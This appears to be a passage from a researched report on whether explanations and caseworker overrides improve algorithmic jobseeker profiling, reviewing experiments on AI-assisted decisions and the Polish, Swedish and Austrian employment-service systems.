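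Fok and Weld support their view with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and 21 of those teams failed to beat the better partner. The remaining three succeeded, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable when the results were already public, so they could have classified them to fit their theory. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites more direct evidence from five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

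### Permits, reviews and logic questions

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that seems to favour explanations. Participants made simulated government decisions on 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands, with the relevant law to hand. They made some decisions without advice and others with advice from either a machine-learning model, shown with its level of certainty, or a set of written rules, which they could read alongside the input data. Both kinds of advice were wrong half the time. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

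| | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Experienced participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no more useful than a coin toss, so the improvement probably came from the information shown with the advice, or from participants examining the case more carefully.

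Janssen and colleagues conclude that understanding the decision combined with experience matters most. Their figures suggest that the two effects add together. Inexperienced participants made 1.2 more correct decisions with visible rules than with machine learning, and experienced participants made 1.1 more, so experience didn't make people any better at using the rules. Most participants were master's students, and "experienced" meant only that they had applied for a Dutch permit themselves. The two systems also made different kinds of mistakes, and those in the rules may simply have been easier to spot.

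The result still fits the checking hypothesis. Every case had an uncontested right answer, and participants could compare the rule on the screen with the law in front of them. Caseworkers could do the same when deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but they can't check a prediction that someone will still be unemployed in a year against any law.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence against explanations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI's answer always came with its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

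On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted phrases reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on this task or the other two. They mostly led people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

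Highlighting does little to help people check an AI's judgment of a review. A highlighted compliment shows only that the review contains a compliment, so the reader still has to read the rest, as they would without the AI. With book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people judged those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

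Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. Results varied enormously between experiments, so explanations could easily have helped on a few tasks despite this average.

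Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Statistical models usually predict long-term unemployment better than caseworkers do, so the hotel reviews may be the closer comparison, except where caseworkers have private information.

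### What child-welfare screeners wanted explained

An explanation can't make a risk score easy to check if the reader doesn't know what the items in the explanation mean. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 child-welfare staff in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Like caseworkers, these screeners know their field well but have no training in data science and little time. A team spends five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a model that used 461 inputs to score risk from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years.

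When the screeners first tried the score without explanations, they tended to disregard it if it contradicted their intuition. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. When asked what would help, the screeners wanted to know why the model had given a particular score and how much each factor had counted. Some also asked what would have to change to lower a child's risk, but the model couldn't be used to work that out because it hadn't learned causal relationships. The screeners had almost no interest in how the model worked in general.

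Zytek and colleagues then built several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tried them on realistic cases. The screeners found a list of factors that raised or lowered the child's score helpful in 92% of their case reviews, but a what-if tool helpful in only 16%. Zytek and colleagues suggest that a what-if tool is useful only to someone who has a particular question in mind, as Maria's caseworker would.

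The names of the factors caused a lot of confusion. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and couldn't see how this would protect anyone. The factor described a gap in the file, which may have correlated with lower risk in past cases for reasons unrelated to the family's safety. Other factors appeared as statements marked "true" or "false", so screeners had to work out what "child has siblings: false" meant for the risk. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, and one could seem important while the other didn't.

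This model was a regression, a type people usually call readable, but even a simple formula is only as clear as its inputs. The researchers fixed several of the problems by merging the age entries, showing ten factors by default and replacing "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings", which a screener can compare with the case notes. An employment service could likewise write "no qualifications recorded" instead of "education: 0".

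Zytek and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this improved decisions. The screeners liked the list of factors, but that is weak evidence that it would help them make better decisions, because a similar list in Portugal made some caseworkers more confident without making them more accurate. The reason screeners gave most often for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition.

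### Explanations that language models write

Language models can turn a list of factors into fluent prose, and agencies such as France Travail are starting to take an interest in such text. It is easier to read than a list, but a wrong score might also be harder to doubt when a confidently worded paragraph explains it.

The experiment closest to jobseeker scoring is reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 participants saw tables of facts about individuals, along with a language model's prediction of whether each person earned above a certain amount or had passed a school course. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw one by the same model, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

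Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations, and probably also when they saw somewhat persuasive ones. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on how often people followed the model, perhaps because readers found them overdone. In an employment office, neutral explanations may therefore be riskier than extremely persuasive ones.

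*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who had almost no way to check the answers. School leavers judged a model's solutions to very hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The table gives the share of right and wrong solutions they accepted, partly calculated from the published accuracy figures.

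| Shown with the solution | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the solution | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, arguments for the solution raised acceptance of right solutions by 14 points and of wrong ones by five. These arguments must therefore have given people some information, although the paper concludes that the usual kinds of explanation persuade people without informing them. People who saw no explanation did hardly better than chance, and 47% of the solutions they accepted were wrong, the highest share in any group. The share was lowest, at 41%, among people who saw arguments on both sides. This was the only kind of explanation that clearly raised acceptance of right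 solutions and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong solutions between them, so the fall in acceptance of wrong solutions from 53% to 47% could easily be chance.

In at least one experiment, a language model's explanations helped people catch more of its mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used law-school logic questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' study, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw its explanations as well as its answers corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. The group that saw explanations also accepted more of its right answers (89% against 62.5%) and had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%.

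Each group had only 20 people, but the gain in accuracy is too large to attribute to chance. The gain is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Fok and Weld had classed written arguments for logic questions as explanations that don't let people check the answer, and Bansal and colleagues found that such arguments made people worse at catching mistakes. The results may differ because of who wrote the arguments. Bansal's team deliberately wrote a case that looked sound for each wrong option, whereas a language model that gets the answer wrong may make a visible mistake in its reasoning. If so, the benefit will shrink as models get better at arguing for wrong answers.

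Cohen and colleagues also tested language-model explanations on visual puzzles, where people have to translate the words back into shapes. People who saw the explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. The contrast between the two tasks fits the checking hypothesis, but many other patterns would fit it too if researchers decided afterwards which tasks count as easy to check. A fairer test would first measure how long people take to check and to solve each task, then use those times to predict where explanations will help.

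A system can also seem more convincing when its separate assessments agree. In the used-car experiment described earlier, some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, as well as the AI's overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, showing them made people less likely to override wrong advice (25% did so, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden). When they disagreed, showing them made no difference to what people did. Yet Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. An employment service that displays two risk scores based on much the same records could create the same false reassurance.

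### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes between telling people more about a system and making them weigh the evidence themselves. To do the latter, an agency could ask caseworkers to record their own judgement before they see the score, delay the score for a minute or two, or ask them why the score might be wrong. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing, and they resemble the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors use to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

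In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), measures that push people to think about a recommendation before accepting it reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They helped most with people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least. Participants also tended to trust and like a system less the more it improved their decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. It also warns that too much interruption can make performance worse. For a caseworker with ten minutes per jobseeker, a two-minute written judgement takes a fifth of the appointment.

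Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can also make people stubborn. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles alone, then showed them an AI's answer, and finally an explanation. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw its answer. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same (49%). For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer were about 42% lower. Nobody in this study saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much of the stubbornness came from committing early.

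Asking for counter-reasons avoids some of this, because people don't have to commit to an answer. The system can also supply the counter-reasons, as in the science problems with arguments on both sides. Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that also gave reasons for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with it less in those cases, as intended, but their decisions didn't become more accurate.

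The least encouraging result comes from the setting most like an employment office. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing measures reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. As with long-term unemployment, the task was to predict what a particular person would do. Extra thought is of limited use without new facts, so an agency that asks caseworkers to do something before they see the score would probably do better to have them ask the jobseeker about recent work, training and job offers, and write down the answers. The caseworker could then compare those answers with "no qualifications recorded" when it appears on the screen.

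## Who may override a score, and at what cost

A caseworker who notices that a score is wrong and wants to change it may still leave it alone because changing it is too difficult. Premise 4 is that the caseworker has the power and time to act. Agencies usually point to a rule that lets caseworkers record a different decision, but that rule alone is not enough.

Suppose the model puts Dorota, the accountant whose degree is missing from her record, in a group that gets no training. To move her, her caseworker needs permission to choose another group, access to the record, and enough time to find out about the degree and act on it. The agency may also require a written reason or a committee's approval, and managers may check who has been changing scores. The caseworker can still override the score, but doing so can bring extra work and scrutiny. If the caseworker decides against it, Dorota goes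 without training.

Suppose a request to override a score takes half an hour to prepare, and the committee grants one request in ten. Caseworkers then spend an average of five hours on requests for each override they get approved. Those who know the odds will stop asking, even in cases the committee would have approved. The agency will receive very few requests, just as it would if its staff agreed with the scores.

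Making overrides slightly harder could be useful if it discourages caseworkers from changing scores on a whim. But caseworkers would then tend to make only the overrides they feel surest about, and the Portuguese experiment suggests that these aren't always the right ones.

Research on oversight has focused on mental limitations such as automation bias. *How context matters* (2025), a study of Polish caseworkers, finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology also shape how well they can oversee a system.

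### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using software based on 24 questions. The software took eight answers, including age, education and time out of work, from existing records. The caseworker chose the other 16 from fixed lists after an interview. The ministry advised caseworkers not to show jobseekers the lists, in case people gave answers that would get them more help. The software added the points for each answer into two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it, and used them to propose a profile.

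Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), show that the Polish ministry fitted its formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry tried different versions on pilot data to get the split it wanted, with about 60% of people in the middle profile. Unlike the Austrian and Swedish models, the formula didn't estimate anyone's chance of finding work, so a caseworker could only ask whether the profile suited the person's needs, not whether a prediction was right.

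People in profile II could get the widest range of support, including training, work experience and subsidised jobs. People in profile I mainly got help finding vacancies, though an office could offer them more in justified cases. About a third of the unemployed were in profile III, which excluded them from most support programmes. The law provided special programmes for them, but few offices ran any. Jobseekers had no right of appeal, so only the caseworker could correct a wrong profile.

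Caseworkers could change any profile if they typed a justification into the system, but they rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that caseworkers altered 0.58% of profiles, citing a 2015 letter from the ministry to the heads of employment offices. This matches the 99.4% acceptance rate that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues give for the first six months. About half the caseworkers changed no profiles in that period, and in nearly a third of offices nobody did. Changes probably became more common later but stayed below 4%.

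Even if every one of those early overrides was right, they corrected only 58 profiles in 10,000. If one profile in ten was wrong, at least 942 of every 1,000 wrong profiles went uncorrected. Overrides could have caught half the errors only if the formula was right nearly 99% of the time, and the highest accuracy reported for any national system is 86%.

### Why Polish caseworkers rarely said no

Blind trust doesn't explain the low override rate. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that caseworkers were reluctant to overrule the system even though they were critical of it. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of employment-office staff called the system useless for their everyday work. Many caseworkers therefore seem to have had the doubts that premise 3 requires, but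 to have been held back by something else.

In their earlier article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attributed part of the reluctance to the written justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes of profile. The ministry's handbook told caseworkers they could change a profile, but its example was a jobseeker whose attitude didn't match his answers. This encouraged caseworkers to look for dishonest jobseekers more than for mistakes in the formula.

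Caseworkers were also short of time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each caseworker, and in December of that year the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the caseworker had to ask. A justification that took three minutes to type would have lengthened the average interview by more than half. Interviews often took place in open-plan or shared offices, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a prison sentence, so caseworkers could miss facts that would have justified an override.

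An override also changed only what a jobseeker could apply for. Programme funding was short, and offices with better results earned bonuses to share among their staff. One manager told the researchers that employees should give training to motivated people from profile I because it would improve the office's figures. A jobseeker whom a caseworker had moved from profile III to profile II could therefore still lose a place to someone who needed it less.

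### Changing the answers instead

Caseworkers could also influence the profile through the answers they entered. They often had to interpret what people said, because the lists of possible answers were incomplete. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless jobseeker, some caseworkers ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem that also applied, such as poor health. Still others made sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the software proposed.

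Conditional answers caused similar difficulties. If Dorota said she would commute three hours a day for a good enough salary, the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as willing to commute. Dorota couldn't see which answer the caseworker ticked, so she couldn't object.

In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that some caseworkers adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker hoped for, while many others treated the computer as the real decision-maker. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe caseworkers working around the system without openly correcting it. The override rate doesn't count these workarounds, so it understates caseworkers' influence.

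A 2019 survey supports this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked caseworkers, one from each of 190 offices, what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Of these, 58% said they always or mostly corrected it, 9% said they did so half the time, and 33% said they mostly or always left it unchanged. If "mostly" means three times in four, the average caseworker corrected nearly 60% of the profiles they thought were wrong. Since caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of all profiles, they would have thought at most about 7% were wrong. That is surprisingly low for a tool with so many critics. Respondents may have exaggerated how often they made corrections, or counted times when they changed an answer instead of the profile.

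Changing an answer can be meaningful oversight when the new answer is true, as with the missing years added to Maria's record. But "too much competition" is a false account of why a homeless man can't find work. Entering it may get him a suitable profile, but it also misleads the next caseworker and hides a gap in the ministry's list from the ministry. This method is also unreliable for anyone who doesn't know how many points each answer carries, and the ministry kept the scoring secret until it lost a court case in 2016.

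The digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon had brought that case. Its 2015 report, which Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) summarises, drew on statistics from 100 offices and called for transparent criteria and a right of appeal. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal found it unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament set out which personal data it could use. That objection would have applied even if caseworkers had changed profiles more often. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

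### Sweden's committee

Sweden made some overrides much harder than others. In 2022 its system could recommend independent job search, job-search assistance from a private provider, or intensive support such as vocational training. Rambjer describes the rules for departing from a recommendation:

| Change the caseworker wanted to make | What it required |
|---|---|
| Into job-search assistance, from either of the other two | A committee's approval |
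| Out of job-search assistance, to either of the other two | A recorded reason, and going against strong advice |
| Between independent search and intensive support | Neither |

The committee seems to be the special working group described in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman's study of the Swedish system. In interviews he cites, some caseworkers said they were reluctant to approach the group because it rarely allowed exceptions. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many refusals caseworkers thought were wrong.

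Caseworkers also had little personal incentive to persist. Jobseekers booked a time slot and met whoever was available, so a caseworker who spent an afternoon on a request might never see the person again. If the request failed, the caseworker's signature would still appear on the letter, with automatically generated reasons that caseworkers were instructed not to change.

These rules made it harder to give someone job-search assistance than to take it away. If wrongly refusing help does more harm than wrongly giving it, this is the wrong way round, because overrides that grant help then need less evidence to justify them. (That leaves out the cost of the extra places, which was presumably what the agency had in mind.)

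But the committee didn't control all spending. A caseworker who thought someone needed more help than the system recommended could choose intensive support without asking anyone. This may have tempted caseworkers to choose a programme because it needed no approval, even if coaching would have suited the jobseeker better.

Caseworkers could also update the model's inputs and run it again. This would correct Dorota's missing degree, but it couldn't account for a fact outside the 26 inputs, such as a tentative job offer. Because caseworkers saw only the recommendation and not the score, they couldn't tell whether a correction had brought someone close to the threshold or barely changed the score.

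Sweden's records only partly show how often caseworkers used their discretion. The 3,161 recorded reasons cover only moves out of job-search assistance, and the data had no single entry for the caseworker's decision. For other cases, Rambjer had to infer the decision from later events, such as whether the person started a programme within three months. An agency will struggle to find out where its model goes wrong if it records only the disagreements it wants to discourage.

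### Austria's exceptions

Austria planned to give its caseworkers more freedom. In the March 2020 AMS training slides *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, Marte-Huainigg calls the system a "second opinion" and says the caseworker makes the decision, with two exceptions.

Caseworkers had the final say on which group a person went into, with two exceptions. The first was when a rule set by the AMS, Austria's public employment service, determined the group. People under 18 went into group B whatever their scores, because the law requires them to be in education or training. People aged 18 to 24 whose scores pointed to group C also went into B, because Austria guarantees them training. Adults with a promise of a job went into group A. The second exception was the "perspective check", which the AMS planned to offer people at risk of being placed in group C. If the check reached a different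 result from the caseworker's, the caseworker would no longer have the final say.

The job-promise rule matters for Maria, whose former colleague has tentatively offered her work in the spring. If her caseworker records this as a firm promise, the rule puts her in group A and the caseworker can't overrule it; if they leave it out, they can still choose the group. The caseworker therefore makes much of the decision when choosing how to describe the offer. According to the slides, an out-of-date job promise can distort the results, as it would if Maria's offer fell through and nobody deleted the entry. When data changed mid-month, the system would not update the result until the next monthly run.

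The AMS also planned to fund some jobseekers regardless of their prospects, including those over 50. Maria is 51, so being in the wrong group might have harmed her less than it would have harmed someone younger.

If a caseworker chose a different group, the computer's group stayed on file, and for the time being the AMS's performance targets used only the computer's group. One target measured how well training worked for people in group B. If a caseworker had moved Yusuf, the warehouse worker with the new forklift certificate, from C to B and sent him on a course that led to a job, the office would have received no credit for his success under that target.

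Because the national launch ended up in court, no one knows how caseworkers would have used these powers. The table compares Austria's plan with the rules in Poland and Sweden.

| | Poland, 2014–2019 | Sweden, 2022 | Austria, 2020 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recommendations could caseworkers change? | All | All, but moves into job-search assistance needed approval | All except those settled by an AMS rule or the perspective check |
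| Did they have to give reasons? | Always | For moves out of job-search assistance | The AMS expected them to |
| What could they see? | The answers and the proposed profile | The recommendation and a list of factors, but no score | Both scores, the group and, for about 70% of people, a list of notable characteristics |
| How could they correct the inputs? | By changing an answer | By updating the data and rerunning the model | By updating the data and waiting for the monthly run |
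| What might put them off? | Lack of time and possible checks by the ministry | A committee that rarely made exceptions | Targets that ignored their changes |

Poland had the simplest rule for overriding a score, yet its caseworkers overrode very few, so the formal rule is a poor guide to how much power caseworkers have in practice. Full discretion isn't enough to ensure meaningful oversight either. Estonia's employment service leaves the decision entirely to its caseworkers, as did the Swiss trial, where many caseworkers never looked at the predictions.

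### Equal treatment and budgets

Agencies have serious reasons for limiting overrides. The Polish ministry wanted every office to use the same criteria, and worried that caseworkers without a mathematical tool would be too subjective. Sweden's government wanted more consistent assessments, and the agency adjusted its thresholds to keep the number of participants within budget. If one Swedish caseworker overrides freely and another never does, two jobseekers with identical circumstances could get different help depending on which caseworker they see. An override that gives one person a place may also take it from someone else. The results of Swedish overrides lend this argument some support.

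But limiting overrides doesn't guarantee equal treatment if caseworkers also supply the inputs. In Poland they entered the answers to two-thirds of the questions. Two caseworkers could easily interpret Dorota's answer about commuting differently, and the formula would then treat her differently depending on who entered it. Discouraging open disagreement may also push caseworkers towards changing the answers, which is harder for managers to check. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also heard unofficially that profiling was a way to cope with too few staff and too little money, so fairness wasn't the only motive.

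Equal treatment also means treating people alike when their circumstances are alike. The model scores Dorota like someone with no qualifications only because her record is wrong. Leaving the error in place for the sake of consistency would treat two people in different circumstances as if they were the same.

The budget argument justifies controlling the total number of places, but an agency can do that without having a committee approve each exception. If a programme has 1,000 places and caseworkers usually add 50 people, the agency can set the threshold so that the model recommends 950. Fifty people near the threshold then lose their recommendation to make room for people whom caseworkers have met and want to help. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well caseworkers choose.

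## Whether caseworkers' overrides improve decisions

Swedish caseworkers seem to have made slightly worse decisions than the system they overrode. Child-protection staff in two American counties seem to have made better decisions than their system, probably because they knew things about each case that the model lacked or had wrong. Both results are evidence about premise 5, that overrides improve decisions, but what counts as an improvement depends on what the agency wants its support programmes to achieve.

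### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Suppose that Karin and Leif both register in Örebro, and one place is left on a coaching programme.

| | Chance of work within six months, alone | With coaching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Leif | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

A perfect risk score would put Karin first, which is right if the place should go to whoever is most likely to stay unemployed. If the agency wants as many people as possible in work, it should give the place to Leif. The expected number of jobs between them would then be 0.80 (0.20 + 0.60), compared with 0.62 if Karin gets the place.

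Sweden's government wanted both things from its employment service. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as *α* × risk + (1 − *α*) × gain, where *α* is the weight on need. That makes 80*α* + 2(1 − *α*) for Karin and 60*α* + 20(1 − *α*) for Leif, so Leif should get the place if *α* is below about 0.47. Rambjer also proves that, for an agency that cares about both aims, ranking people by risk is always best only if the gain from a programme never rises with a person's chance of finding work alone. Karin and Leif break that rule. Studies generally find that people at higher risk gain more from programmes, but they compare broad groups, and an average can't settle a choice between two people. (Detention before trial is simpler, because the people most likely to offend are also the ones whose detention prevents most offences.)

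So even if the score is perfect, a caseworker still has to judge who would benefit from the programme. Leif may mention that he has spent months applying for jobs he isn't qualified for, which a coach could quickly correct. Karin may be waiting for a knee operation and unable to use the coaching until she has had it. But judging who would benefit is harder than judging risk, because the caseworker has to predict how each person would do with the programme as well as without it.

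### The outcome nobody sees

The system might have left Leif to search alone. If he gets the coaching instead and finds a job, the records don't show whether he would have found one anyway. This makes it hard to compare caseworkers' decisions with those of the system they override. Looking at people who did search alone doesn't solve the problem, because caseworkers chose them, perhaps for reasons that also affect their chances of finding work.

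Researchers can avoid this problem in Sweden because the booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers largely by chance. Rambjer tested this and found that characteristics that strongly predict a jobseeker's score, such as age and disability, barely predict whether their caseworker overrides often. Private contractors do the coaching and a separate unit monitors job searches, so caseworkers affect outcomes mainly through the decision itself.

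Some caseworkers leave more people to search alone than others do, and Rambjer uses this variation to estimate the missing outcomes. For example, among jobseekers whose scores are above some threshold, caseworkers who leave 80% to search alone might see 60% of those find work, while caseworkers who leave 90% might see 58%. If the trend continues in a straight line, a caseworker who left all of them to search alone would see 56% find work. Since every caseworker meets much the same mix of people, 56% is an estimate of what would have happened if the agency had applied that threshold with no overrides. Rambjer can then compare it with the result of a caseworker who left the same share of jobseekers to search alone as the threshold would, but picked different ones.

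The method comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail judges. It depends on the trend being a straight line. In Sweden the line doesn't have to be extended far, because caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of people to search alone. Without the straight-line assumption, the range of possible results for the system is wide enough to include the caseworkers' own result.

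### What overrides did in Sweden

In the 130,705 Swedish decisions described earlier, the average caseworker overrode 13.5% of recommendations, counting only changes between searching alone and joining a programme. About six in ten of these overrides gave people more help than the system recommended. Caseworkers also rejected most of its recommendations for intensive support, and nearly three-quarters of the people concerned ended up searching alone.

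Of the people caseworkers left to search for work alone, 1.3 percentage points fewer found full-time work within six months than if caseworkers had filled the same number of programme places by the system's ranking. The share would have been higher if caseworkers were better than the system at finding the people who most needed help. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the system. The raw averages don't show this gap, since 56.5% of the people left to search alone found work and 56.6% would have been expected to with no overrides. But caseworkers had sent more people to programmes than the system would have, and removing more of the weakest candidates should have raised the share among those left.

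The system itself was only modestly useful. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 57% for random classification, and a manual check found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or course of study missing from the registers that supplied its training data. Compared with choosing people at random, following the system raised employment among those left to search alone by just 1.8 points, and caseworkers' decisions raised it by about 0.5. (Rambjer's text describes the caseworkers' figure as a loss, but the results table lists it as a gain, which the other two figures also imply.) Using the model's ranking without the agency's thresholds, which varied with time unemployed, would have raised employment by 2.8 points, so the thresholds reduced the gain by nearly as much as the overrides did.

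Overrides also failed the second standard, total employment. Jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with an average override rate were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be in full-time work within six months than they would have been if the caseworker had made no overrides. That is about one job lost for every ten overrides. Allowing only for sampling error, the loss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4 points. At twelve months, with data on fewer than half the cases, the estimated loss was about 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Total earnings, however, were still about 3% lower.

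Six months is a short time to judge a programme, because people have less time to apply for jobs while they are on one, and training may take more than a year to improve their job prospects. Rambjer repeated the analysis without the people who were still on a programme at six months, and the loss shrank only a little. The timing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole loss, but a course that leads to a better job in the second year would still count here as a mistake. The separate estimates for granting and refusing help are also too imprecise to show which overrides did the harm.

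The way the study classifies cases probably makes caseworkers' decisions look better than they were. For many cases, it treats anyone who didn't start a programme within three months as having been left to search alone. If a caseworker sent someone to intensive support and that person found a job before it began, the case would therefore look like a successful override.

### What the caseworkers were trying to do

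Poor prediction is only part of the explanation. The table shows the main reasons caseworkers recorded for leaving people to search alone when the system had recommended job-search assistance, with employment rates calculated from Rambjer's estimates. For comparison, about 56% of all jobseekers would find full-time work within six months if they searched alone.

| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | In full-time work within six months |
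|---|---|---|
| Already working a little, or starting a job soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good prospects, in the caseworker's view | 502 | 62% |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

People whom caseworkers judged to have good prospects did better than the average jobseeker, which suggests that caseworkers have some skill at prediction. Their skill is hard to estimate because most people in the table had been unemployed for at least six months, while the average covers jobseekers in general.

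The last three rows show caseworkers overriding for reasons that have little to do with risk. Agency guidelines excluded people who sat on a company board, already had help elsewhere, or were about to start work. These three groups make up nearly three-quarters of the cases in the table. Following every recommendation would have meant offering them places they weren't eligible for, so part of the caseworkers' poor result comes from applying the agency's criteria. The agency could have asked about most of these things on the registration form and kept them out of the override statistics.

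People who declined help had the worst prospects. Caseworkers were supposed to consider jobseekers' wishes but could insist, and they should have done so more often if help was meant for those who needed it most. But someone who doesn't want coaching may get little out of it, so caseworkers may have been right not to insist more often if the aim was to help those who would benefit most.

Rambjer suggests that caseworkers were trying to pick people who would benefit, and were bad at it. That fits the fall in total employment, but nobody asked the caseworkers, and the eligibility rules could explain some of the same pattern. Caseworkers may also have reacted little to the recommendation. The share of people they left to search alone changed smoothly across the score threshold where the recommendation switched, so the "overrides" near it may have been decisions they would have made anyway.

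The caseworkers who judged need better than the system also had more of their jobseekers in work after six months (43%, compared with 37.5% for the others). Rambjer had sorted the caseworkers by the employment of jobseekers left to search alone, who were the great majority, so this difference is less informative than it seems. The caseworkers who did better than the system had no more experience than their colleagues and overrode it slightly less often.

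### Immigrants and people born in Sweden

The system recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. After caseworkers' overrides, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%. Rambjer measures bias by comparing the gap between these rates with the two groups' average prospects, and so counts the change as a gain in fairness.

This measure of bias is open to question. When only a small share of people qualify for help, a modest difference between two groups' average prospects can produce a large difference in how often they qualify. If prospects in two groups average 55% and 50%, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 4% of the first group and 7% of the second will fall below 20%. A perfectly accurate score would then recommend help for the second group over one and a half times as often. Some of the Swedish gap may arise this way,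 though the model may also exaggerate differences because it relies on postcode data.

The extra places don't seem to have helped the Swedish-born much, at least in the short run. Their employment at six months fell as overrides increased, by about 1.6 points at the average override rate. Rambjer found no clear effect on immigrants, but that estimate is so imprecise that overrides may have hurt them just as much.

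### What the Swedish study leaves open

Rambjer's study doesn't test explanations, because it has no comparison group for them. It lists ranked factors only as a feature of the model introduced in April 2023, but according to Berman, caseworkers also saw such a list with the model it replaced.

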